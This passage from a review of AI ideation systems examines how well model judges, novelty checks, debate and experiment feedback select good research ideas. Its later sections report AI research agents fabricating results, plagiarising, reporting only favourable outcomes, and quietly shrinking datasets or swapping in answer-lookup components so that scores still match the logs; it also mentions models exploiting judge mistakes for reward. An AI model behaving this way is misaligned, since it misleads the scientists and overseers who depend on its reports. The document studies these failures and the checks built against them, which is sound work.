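The pool also held only about 200 distinct ideas among the 4,000 per topic, because each new batch repeated more of the earlier ones. A perfect judge's top pick from 4,000 unrelated ideas would average about 3.6 standard deviations above the mean in quality, and its top pick from 200 would average about 2.7. If the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with true quality, these averages fall to 1.1 and 0.8, so a better judge would have helped far more than 3,800 extra distinct ideas.

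Models have improved greatly since 2024, but they still fall short at some research work. Hong tested six recent models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The tasks include graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, 2026), so only some resemble judging a hypothesis.

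Progress in AI criticism looks uneven. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors usually preferred AI-written reviews of unpublished papers to reviews by well-paid experts. An AI judge did too, but that is weaker evidence because models tend to favor their own output. These reviews assessed completed papers, however, and a reviewer can give excellent advice on a paper without knowing which of two untested ideas deserves a year's work.

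Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, found a similar divide in political science. The newest models designed better studies than a leading researcher had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. Hall and Myers also mention broader analyses in which AI's "experimental research taste" now exceeds that of human experts, so the weakness may not apply to every field or kind of choice. If a system's judge has this weakness, the critic could turn every bee proposal into a sound experiment and the tournament could still choose a dull one.

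### Predicting which idea will work

Another reason to question expert ratings as a standard is that human ideas overtook the AI's on many measures when researchers carried out both in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025). Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, therefore tested judges against experimental results. They took pairs of competing methods from AI papers, such as two ways of getting round a chatbot's safety training, and asked the judges which had won on more benchmarks. Each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

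Without special training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, even with a tool that searched for related papers. After fine-tuning on the outcomes of 6,000 earlier pairs, it scored 77%.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but the score expected from random guessing depends on how a model guesses. They showed each pair twice, with the order reversed, and counted an answer as correct only if the model chose the right idea both times. Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, put the score for random guessing at 25%, because a model that guesses afresh each time has to be right twice. A model that guesses once and sticks to its choice would score 50%. A score of 52% could therefore come from a model that is consistent but has no ability to pick the better idea,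 or from one that has some ability but is inconsistent.

Some judges are very inconsistent. Mule and colleagues gave Wen and colleagues' test to Qwen3-8B, a small model, without training it or letting it reason first. It chose the right idea in both orders for fewer than 3% of the pairs, far worse than either kind of guessing, so it must have chosen mostly by position. A tournament that showed each pair only once would not have revealed this.

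Human experts also found the task hard. Wen and colleagues had five researchers predict the winner of each of 45 pairs in their own speciality, spending about nine minutes per pair. The majority was right on 22 pairs and the fine-tuned system on 29. The best expert on each topic, picked afterwards from the same answers, would have got 27. The system did well, especially since it had to choose correctly whichever idea came first, but a lead of seven pairs out of 45 is not firm evidence that it beats experts.

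A smaller experiment from the same work compared ways of supplying related papers to GPT-4.1 before fine-tuning. On 600 pairs, the model scored 42.0% with no papers, 38.8% with abstracts and 53.0% with summaries of the full papers. Abstracts alone made it favour older ideas. Many ideation systems give their critics only abstracts, which could have the same effect.

The second experiment tested whether reasoning helps. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write explanations for the outcomes of past pairs, kept those that led to the right answer, and trained the model on them. It scored 48%, compared with 77% when trained on the outcomes alone. The model could evidently learn which ideas tend to work without learning to explain why. Its plausible explanations were a poor substitute for outcomes as training data, which is a problem for adversarial review because it consists almost entirely of such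 explanations.

Papers usually report that their new method won, so the system may have reached some of its 77% accuracy by recognising which description sounds like a paper's own proposal. Wen and colleagues tested for such shortcuts. The system was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas did not mislead it. They also tested 289 other possible shortcuts, such as preferring the more specialised idea, and the system still averaged 68.5% accuracy when a shortcut pointed to the wrong answer.

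Unpublished ideas are a better test. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each of 35 ideas from Si and colleagues' earlier project. From these, Wen and colleagues got 33 comparisons between a new idea and an existing method. The system got 21 right, or 63.6%. This is encouraging but hard to interpret without knowing how often the existing method won. If it won 21 times, a judge that always picked the existing method would have done just as well, despite being useless for choosing among new ideas.

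Mule and colleagues showed that a small model can serve as a judge. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on results from public leaderboards in language processing, and it predicted 77.1% of new pairs correctly, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without fine-tuning. On leaderboards from other areas, such as speech synthesis and predicting molecular properties, the fine-tuned model scored only 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5. Versions trained to reason before answering did slightly better on these, scoring at most 49.1%.

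The drop in performance outside language processing matters for an ideation system that serves biologists. Nobody has thousands of paired outcomes for hypotheses about bees, and there is no obvious reason a judge trained on AI benchmarks could predict whether caged bees fed identical pollen will survive long enough to give a result. Drug screening may be more promising, because laboratories already test many compounds in the same way and record which ones work.

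Predicting results, even very accurately, is only part of judging research ideas. A small change to a familiar method may be the most likely to succeed on a benchmark and still be the least interesting of the ideas considered.

### Has somebody already done it?

Novelty looks easier to check than future success because, if an idea is old, the evidence already exists, although it can be difficult to find. Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to assume that AI-generated research documents copied earlier work, and to look for the source. The 50 documents were 36 new proposals written with Si and colleagues' software, four examples that Si and colleagues had published, and ten papers from the AI Scientist, an automated research system from the company Sakana AI.

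The experts judged that 18 of the 50 documents had copied a method outright or taken much of it from a few papers without credit. Gupta and Pruthi then wrote to the researchers behind the earlier papers, who confirmed 12 cases, or 24% of the total. The experts considered only two of the 50 completely original.

One of Si and colleagues' published examples proposed measuring a model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". An earlier paper had described the same method step by step but called the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix". The experts who reviewed the proposal for the study did not notice. Reviewers did check for earlier work, and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to existing papers as evidence that an idea was not new. But a reviewer scoring several qualities in half an hour will miss things that a determined search would find.

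Gupta and Pruthi gave their experts no human-written proposals, so we can't compare the 24% with the share of those that would have failed the same hostile search. Experts told to assume copying may also see it too readily. In four cases, the researchers whose work had supposedly been copied lowered the expert's similarity score by at least two points on the five-point scale. Still, a scientist who spends months on one of the 12 confirmed copies wastes that time, whether or not human-written proposals have the same problem.

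Si and colleagues' software checks each proposal for novelty by searching for similar papers and comparing the closest ten with the proposal. This check rejects only about 1% of proposals. To find out why such checks fail, Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o write disguised copies of 480 papers and then tested whether models could detect the copies.

| What the model could use | Copies detected by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Copies detected by GPT-4o |
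|---|---|---|
| Only what it had learned in training | 1.3% | 32.7% |
| A search engine for papers | 51.3% | 68.5% |
| The original paper itself | 88.8% | 89.0% |

When given the original paper, both models usually recognised the copy. If they compared papers just as well after a search, the search must have found the original about 58% of the time for Claude and 77% for GPT-4o. Finding the right paper was therefore a bigger problem than understanding it. GPT-4o wrote the copies, which may explain its higher score without search.

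Every document in this test was a copy, so a detector that called everything a copy would have scored 100%. The results therefore don't show how often these checks reject new ideas. Google's search ablation, in which Co-Scientist's reviewer gave published ideas much lower novelty scores, has the same limitation.

Joeran Beel and colleagues found a similar weakness in their independent 2025 evaluation, *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*. They report that the system's literature check often labelled established ideas as novel, including micro-batching, a technique that splits a batch of training examples into smaller pieces.

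Adding debaters will not help much if they all read the same search results, because none of them can cite a paper that the search missed. Three agents that each have a 58% chance of finding the original would together find it 93% of the time if their searches were independent, but only 58% of the time if they all used the same query. Designers who want a better novelty check should therefore make the agents search in different ways before adding debate.

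### Does debate make a better judge?

Google's Co-Scientist paper cites an experiment in which debate helped judges. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had judges choose between two answers to questions about stories they could not read. Two debaters who had the story argued for opposite answers and could quote from it, and a program checked their quotations. Language-model judges chose correctly 48% of the time without a debate and 76% after reading one. For human judges, the figures were 60% and 88%.

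This works because the debaters know something the judge does not. The story contains the answer, so the debater with the correct answer can usually find a passage that supports it. In most ideation systems, however, the debaters and the judge run on the same model and read the same material. If two agents argue about whether a fungicide kills the bees' gut bacteria, neither has a text with the answer, because nobody has done the experiment.

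Parts of judging a research idea resemble the story questions. One agent might find a paper that used the same caged-bee experiment, and the judge could then read it. An agent could also cite evidence on factual claims, such as whether the fungicide reaches the gut. Khan and colleagues' results therefore support using debate to check novelty and facts when the debaters bring evidence. They give much less support for using it to predict whether an untested hypothesis is true or to decide which of two sound proposals matters more.

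*Debate as Reward* compares a single-call judge with a multi-agent debating judge on a task closer to ideation. Seven experts had decided whether each of 177 generated ideas matched the method in a given abstract. The first judge made each decision in one call. The second used two analyst agents, which broke both methods into components and challenged each other's comparison before an evaluator decided.

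| Judge | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Two analysts and an evaluator | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.78 |

Precision is the share of accepted ideas that matched, and recall is the share of matching ideas that the judge accepted. The figures imply that about 55 of the 177 ideas matched. The single judge accepted roughly 27 of these and about five that did not match. The debating judge accepted about 16 matching ideas and none that did not match, but missed almost 40 that did. Debate therefore made the judge stricter and slightly less accurate overall.

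Strictness is useful in training because a model will exploit any mistake that earns it a reward, as the placeholder trick showed. But the perfect precision is uncertain because it is based on only about 16 acceptances. A judge whose true precision was 83% would have a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes in that many. The researchers also used the same 177 ideas to compare more than 50 prompts and several combinations of agents, so the winning design may have won partly because it suited those particular ideas.

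Requiring three separate calls to agree would probably also have reduced the number of false matches the judge accepted, at a similar cost and without any debate. The researchers compared alternatives such as keyword matching and text similarity, but not this one.

The final design has no agent called a critic. An earlier version had a Moderator, an Analyst, a Critic and an Evaluator. The researchers found that a second Analyst could replace both the Moderator and the Critic. Adding another Critic and Analyst to the original four reduced recall to 0.20. Removing the Evaluator, which weighs the objections, reduced recall to 0.03, so the committee rejected almost everything.

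Experts later rated ideas for 30 open research questions. The trained model's ideas scored 3.43 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.83 for the same model before training, and 3.38 for expected effectiveness, compared with 2.93. Feasibility fell slightly, from 3.29 to 3.13. However, the trained model wrote ten ideas for each question and submitted the one it considered most novel, whereas the untrained model wrote only one. The study also had no comparison model trained with the single-call judge, so the ratings can't show whether the debate between analysts improved the ideas.

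A judge this strict would also suit training better than a system that shows a scientist its best 20 hypotheses. In training, a missed match does little harm because the model will produce many more ideas. For the scientist, losing a good idea is worse than seeing a bad one, because she can dismiss a bad proposal in a few minutes but will never see a good one that the judge rejected.

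## Do the ideas that critics prefer succeed when tried?

Carrying out a research idea is slow and expensive, but it can reveal faults that every judge missed. In the largest experiment of this kind, expert reviewers initially preferred AI-generated ideas to human ones, but the AI ideas lost their lead once other researchers had tested them. The experiment did not include a debating system, and nobody appears to have tested whether debate makes an idea more likely to succeed.

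### Forty-three projects

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si and colleagues used human and AI ideas from their earlier study, all of which proposed new ways of prompting language models, across seven topics. They asked experienced researchers which topics they preferred and gave each one a random idea from those topics to carry out. This kept the researchers within their expertise but prevented them from choosing the most promising ideas. The researchers did not know whether a person or a model had written their idea.

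Each participant had three months to write the code, run the experiments and produce a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ones. Only one dropped out because of the idea itself, which was too vague to carry out.

Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from. They wrote 181 reviews, four or five per project, on a form much like the one for the original proposals. The table shows the average scores out of 10.

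| Measure | AI ideas, before and after | Change | Human ideas, before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

Reviewers may be stricter with a finished paper than with a proposal. That could explain why the overall score of the human ideas also fell, but not the additional 1.35 points that the AI ideas lost. Careless work on the AI ideas is also an unlikely explanation, because reviewers gave both groups the same average score for code quality and nearly the same score for how closely the project followed the original idea.

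There is strong evidence that AI ideas' scores fell more than those of human ideas, but weaker evidence that the AI ideas ended up worse. Human ideas scored significantly higher on everything except novelty if each of the 181 reviews counts as a separate data point, but reviews of the same project are not independent. With one average score per project, none of the final differences is statistically significant.

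Proposals' scores were mostly a poor guide to their scores after execution, which is more worrying for a system that selects ideas. The AI ideas that excited reviewers most as proposals tended to be less exciting as finished projects. That pattern might not hold up, since there were only 24 ideas, but it gives no support to choosing AI ideas by how exciting they sound.

None of this measures the effect of debate, because no panel of critics argued over the drafts. A single agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the AI ideas, and a tournament ranked them. A debating system might have produced ideas that held up better when tried, or ideas that seemed even more promising as proposals but disappointed more when tried.

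### What reviewers noticed only afterwards

Participants made about three changes to each idea, mostly to details such as sample sizes, datasets and prompts. In six of the AI ideas, they replaced the proposed human evaluation with automatic scoring to save time and money. None of the human ideas needed this change.

One of the six, "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", called for recruiting native speakers and cultural experts to rate a model's answers, which reviewers of the proposal had liked. The participant used an LLM judge instead, and a reviewer of the finished project complained that nobody could tell whether the answers had become more culturally appropriate. However, leaving out all six ideas did not change the main result.

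A bigger difference was that reviewers of the proposals had to guess whether the methods would work. Many assumed they would and judged how interesting that success would be. One called the outcome of an AI idea "pretty hard to predict" and noted that there might be no paper if the method failed. Reviewers of the finished projects could see the results, for example that "Empathetic Cascading Networks" did little better than a basic prompt asking the model to show empathy.

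The reviewers of finished projects also criticized the experiments' design. One project compared its method only with the simplest alternatives, although well-known benchmarks existed. Another used different metrics from earlier work, and a third needed a lot of computing power.

An attentive critic could have found many of these design faults in the proposals. The methodology checklist in *Tree-of-Concerns*, for instance, covers missing comparisons and measures that favor the proposed method. Such criticism can save a researcher a hundred hours by exposing a weak method sooner, but adding a stronger comparison does not make the method work.

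### Faults on paper and faults in the world

The revised bee experiment exposes every caged bee to a parasite but gives only half of them the fungicide. A critic could still object that if more of the fungicide group die, the fungicide might have poisoned them directly, without involving gut bacteria or the parasite. The experiment needs another group that gets the fungicide but not the parasite.

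| Possible fault in the bee proposal | How to find it |
|---|---|
| Another laboratory has already done the experiment | A search that finds the paper |
| No bees get the fungicide without the parasite | Careful reading |
| The plan needs summer worker bees to live for a year | Basic knowledge of honeybees |
| Too little fungicide reaches the gut to matter | A published measurement, or a new one |
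| Caged bees die of stress before the infection develops | A pilot experiment, unless somebody has reported one |
| Bees that lose the gut bacteria resist the parasite anyway | The experiment itself |

A critic with a good search tool has a fair chance of finding the first three faults, because they concern the plan or other people's published work. Debate can't settle the last one, which depends on how bees respond to something nobody has tried.

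LLM critics may emphasize the wrong faults even among those they can find. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which LLM reviews of papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty, compared with expert reviews. Such a critic would be more likely to ask for the missing bee group than to notice that the experiment had been done before.

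Feasibility is also hard to judge in advance. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* used four LLM reviewers to screen ideas and asked the people who wrote the original papers whether the ideas were practical. An automated research system then attempted the four best candidates, and three failed during implementation or evaluation. Those three required complex model training or close coordination between agents, while the fourth only required sampling a model's answers and analysing them.

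The three ideas that failed may not have been bad, because a better programmer might have made them work. Feasibility depends on who does the work, so a critic that checks only whether an experiment is possible in principle will approve plans that the available system cannot carry out.

### Feeding results back

Some systems now run the experiments themselves and use the results to write the next ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built one for two machine-learning problems. One was to train a small language model to a set standard as quickly as possible, and the other was to improve on GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method, when teaching a small model to solve mathematics problems.

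The system turns a written idea into a score in three steps:

1. A coding model writes ten versions of the change to the existing program, and repairs any that don't fit. The system takes the first version that fits.
2. A scheduler finds free processors for the experiment.
3. A worker runs it and records the score, or records a failure if the code crashes.

The generator writes the first batch of ideas without feedback. From the second batch on, it writes some ideas by combining earlier ones that beat the starting program. It writes the rest after reading a random sample of earlier ideas, with an instruction to propose something completely different. The share of combined ideas starts at half and gradually grows.

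On the mathematics task, the starting program reached 48.0% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 60.4% with the best of 50 ideas written without feedback and 69.4% with the search. The best student in a Stanford course with the same assignment reached 68.8%. On the speed task, Claude Opus 4.5 cut the training time from 35.9 minutes to 19.7, but the best human solution took under 2.1 minutes.

The most useful comparison for judging feedback used GPT-5 on the speed task. In one version, GPT-5 wrote up to 240 independent ideas, and the system ran them all and kept the best. In the other, it wrote the same number in three batches and was given the results after each batch. The second version was clearly ahead from the second batch on. Both versions had the same number of ideas, so this advantage did not come from more attempts.

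This is best-of-N selection with a perfect judge, at least for this one score, because the system ran every idea instead of asking a model which looked best. Feedback still did better, but the generator receiving it also saw the text of its earlier ideas, which could have helped it avoid repeating them. Giving the generator those ideas without their results would show how much the results contributed.

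With feedback, Claude Opus 4.5 kept finding better ideas as the search went on, while GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 soon levelled off. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may go further.

Si and colleagues also used the results as a reward for training another model, Qwen3-30B, to write ideas. Training improved its average idea but not its best one, because the model converged on a few simple changes that were easy to implement. This can be bad for discovery. Suppose a model's ideas follow a bell curve with an average score of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. The best of 100 will score about 62.5. If training raises the average to 55 but shrinks the standard deviation to 2, the best of 100 will score only about 60.

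### What results add to criticism

An experimental result can contain information that neither the generator nor the critic had. In the mathematics task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that a simpler method worked better than GRPO in this setup. The simpler method dropped clipping, which limits how far one training step can change the model. A critic familiar with the literature could easily have raised a sensible-sounding objection to removing this standard safeguard.

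A low score doesn't show whether the idea was bad, the settings were poor or the code had a bug, but criticism can explain what is wrong. When GPT-5 implemented Claude Sonnet 4.5's ideas for the mathematics task, only 42% ran successfully, compared with 84% when Claude implemented its own. A system that treated every crash as evidence against the idea would have rejected many ideas because of which model wrote the code.

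Criticism is also much faster than running experiments. Each training run in the speed task lasted 25 minutes, so testing 800 ideas took about 333 hours of running time, spread over many processors. A model could read 800 proposals in a small fraction of that time. For the bees, a single result might take a whole summer. It therefore makes sense to use critics to remove copied ideas and broken designs before running anything, then use experiments to choose among the rest.

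A third option is to predict the results. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) describes training models on feedback from another model that forecasts how experiments will turn out, because running them all costs too much. Like the system Wen and colleagues trained on past outcomes, such a forecaster learns from experiments rather than from arguments about them. But the model being trained may learn to write ideas that the forecaster overrates, so researchers still need to run some experiments to check the forecasts.

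Results help only if the system uses them. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a study in which agents could run experiments to solve chemistry problems, such as working out what a mystery solution contained, but often ignored their own evidence. The search that Si, Yang and colleagues built partly avoids this problem because a program, rather than the model, compares each idea's score with the baseline and picks the winners.

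Whether an idea counts as a success also depends on the measure used. *NeuriCo*, a system that its developers ran 180 times on more than 60 machine-learning ideas, carried out experiments well and reported null results honestly, but its agents could not judge the quality of the research. Even when an experiment shows that a method raised a score by two points, somebody still has to decide whether that gain matters.

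Si, Yang and colleagues did not include a version with verbal criticism, so their experiment cannot show how much critics would have added to the results, or how close critics alone could have come to matching them.

### Co-Scientist with real experiments

*Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* describes how Google's August 2026 extension of Co-Scientist also connects ideas to experiments, with tests in materials science, biology and computer science. These tests go beyond the earlier drug and gene-transfer results because the system could adjust its plans in response to their results.

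In one test, Co-Scientist looked for a safer way to make an MXene, a material built from extremely thin layers. The known route uses a hazardous etching process. According to TechFeed's summary of a report in The Decoder, after 25 rounds of human feedback the new recipe produced a layered material similar to the target. Its atomic structure is still unconfirmed. Confirmation matters because, as Ding and colleagues note, the team behind A-Lab, an earlier automated laboratory, reported making dozens of new compounds, and other scientists later questioned how they had been identified.

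In the computer-science test, Co-Scientist designed a medical question-answering system after people had set up the task. The system beat six leading models on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. Three doctors compared its answers with those of Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which was which. They rated its answers significantly better in only one of nine categories, risk of harm. The automatic scores generally agreed poorly with the doctors' judgements.

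That gap resembles the one between the tournament ratings and expert rankings in Google's first paper. Running an experiment doesn't remove the problem of a bad judge if another model scores the outcome.

### Checking papers against experiment logs

The same project tested a different kind of adversarial review, done after the experiments. Co-Scientist can write a complete research paper, and Google added "reliability modules" to stop it from inventing results. One part penalises fabrication and plagiarism. Another compares each numerical claim in the paper with the log of the code's output and removes claims that don't match.

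Thirty experts assessed 150 AI-written papers in a double-blind study, producing 450 reviews, or three per paper. TechFeed reports these results:

| Problem | Co-Scientist with the modules | Without the modules | A rival system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated main results | 4% | 46% | 90% |
| Entirely fabricated data | 0% | Not reported | 44% |
| Content close to plagiarism | 16% | Not reported | 60% |

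Assuming each system wrote 50 of the papers, the modules cut the number with fabricated main results from 23 to two, a difference too large for chance to plausibly explain. This is some of the best evidence that a checking step can improve what an AI research system produces. The check works because it can compare the paper with the log, which records what the code did regardless of how persuasive the paper is.

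But the study tested the vetting of papers, not of ideas, so a paper that honestly reported a useless method would pass. The modules might make a system's ideas look worse, because the system could no longer present a failed experiment as a success. The result doesn't show that Co-Scientist's critics choose better hypotheses, or that debate improves them.

Checking that a paper's scores match the experiment logs also misses some kinds of deception. *Beyond Execution* (2026) describes agents that quietly shrink a dataset, cut the training budget, or replace a component that failed to learn with one that looks up the answers. The code runs and the scores may match, but the experiment is not the one the paper describes. Samuel Schmidgall, who led the Google project, told The Decoder that some papers still described methods that differed from the code, and that some reported only favourable results.

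Other developers are building checks for these problems. Google Research's *Science One Framework* traces claims back to their evidence, looking for references that don't exist, scores that rerunning the code doesn't reproduce, and methods that differ from the code. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) gave audit agents a record of each step in a project and used them to look for incorrect claims, prevent test data from leaking into the work, and detect downloads that broke the rules.

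### The trial that would settle it

To find out whether review makes ideas more successful, researchers could randomly assign ideas to review or no review and then carry them out. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* already provides most of the method. The trial could work like this:

1. Choose a set of research goals, and use the same model and search tools for all of them.
2. Randomly decide for each goal how the system spends a fixed budget. It either debates and revises a draft, or writes independent drafts and picks one.
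3. Rewrite every final proposal in the same format and at a similar length, without any trace of the debate.
4. Assign the proposals at random to researchers who don't know which method produced them.
5. Have other experts score the finished projects, also without knowing.

Both groups should use the same judge whenever they choose between drafts. A third group, in which the system writes only one draft, would help separate the three effects that most studies combine. Comparing that single draft with the best of many would measure the benefit of selection and extra attempts, and comparing the best of many with the debated proposal would show whether debate is a better use of the same computation.

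The rules for changing ideas need special care because participants in the earlier experiment improved datasets, metrics and comparisons as they worked, and critics complain about exactly these things. If participants repair the unreviewed proposals themselves, the final papers could look equally good even though the critics' feedback was useful. The researchers should therefore record every repair, the hours spent, and any idea that proved impossible. A critic that saves each researcher 30 hours is valuable even if the final scores don't change.

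The number of projects depends on how large an effect the researchers want to detect. A standard formula for the number in each group is

n ≈ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ² / d²

σ is the standard deviation of the projects' scores, and d is the difference between the groups. The constants give the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The significance tests on the 43 earlier projects imply that σ is about one point for the overall score. Detecting a half-point benefit would therefore take 63 projects per group, or 126 for a two-group trial, while detecting a full-point benefit would take 16 per group.

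At the earlier average of 103 hours per project, 126 projects would take about 13,000 hours. Si and colleagues paid participants $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and reviewers $50 per review. At those rates, with four reviews per project, the trial would cost about $360,000 before computing costs. That is a lot for a university group but very little for a company that sells an ideation system.

No published study appears to have run a controlled trial of whether ideas reviewed by critics succeed more often than unreviewed ones. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* randomly assigned finished ideas to researchers to carry out, but it compared human ideas with AI ideas. Si, Yang and colleagues compared two methods with the same number of ideas each, but they tested feedback from experiments and used no critics. Google's laboratory tests of Co-Scientist included no unreviewed ideas for comparison.

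A smaller version could build on the automated system for machine-learning ideas, since Si, Yang and colleagues have released its test environments. Researchers could have agents debate and revise one group of ideas before the system runs them, then compare the results with those from independent ideas produced with the same number of tokens. Each result would take minutes instead of a hundred hours of human work. The comparison would show whether debate helps, but only on problems with a clear score, where success is easiest to measure.
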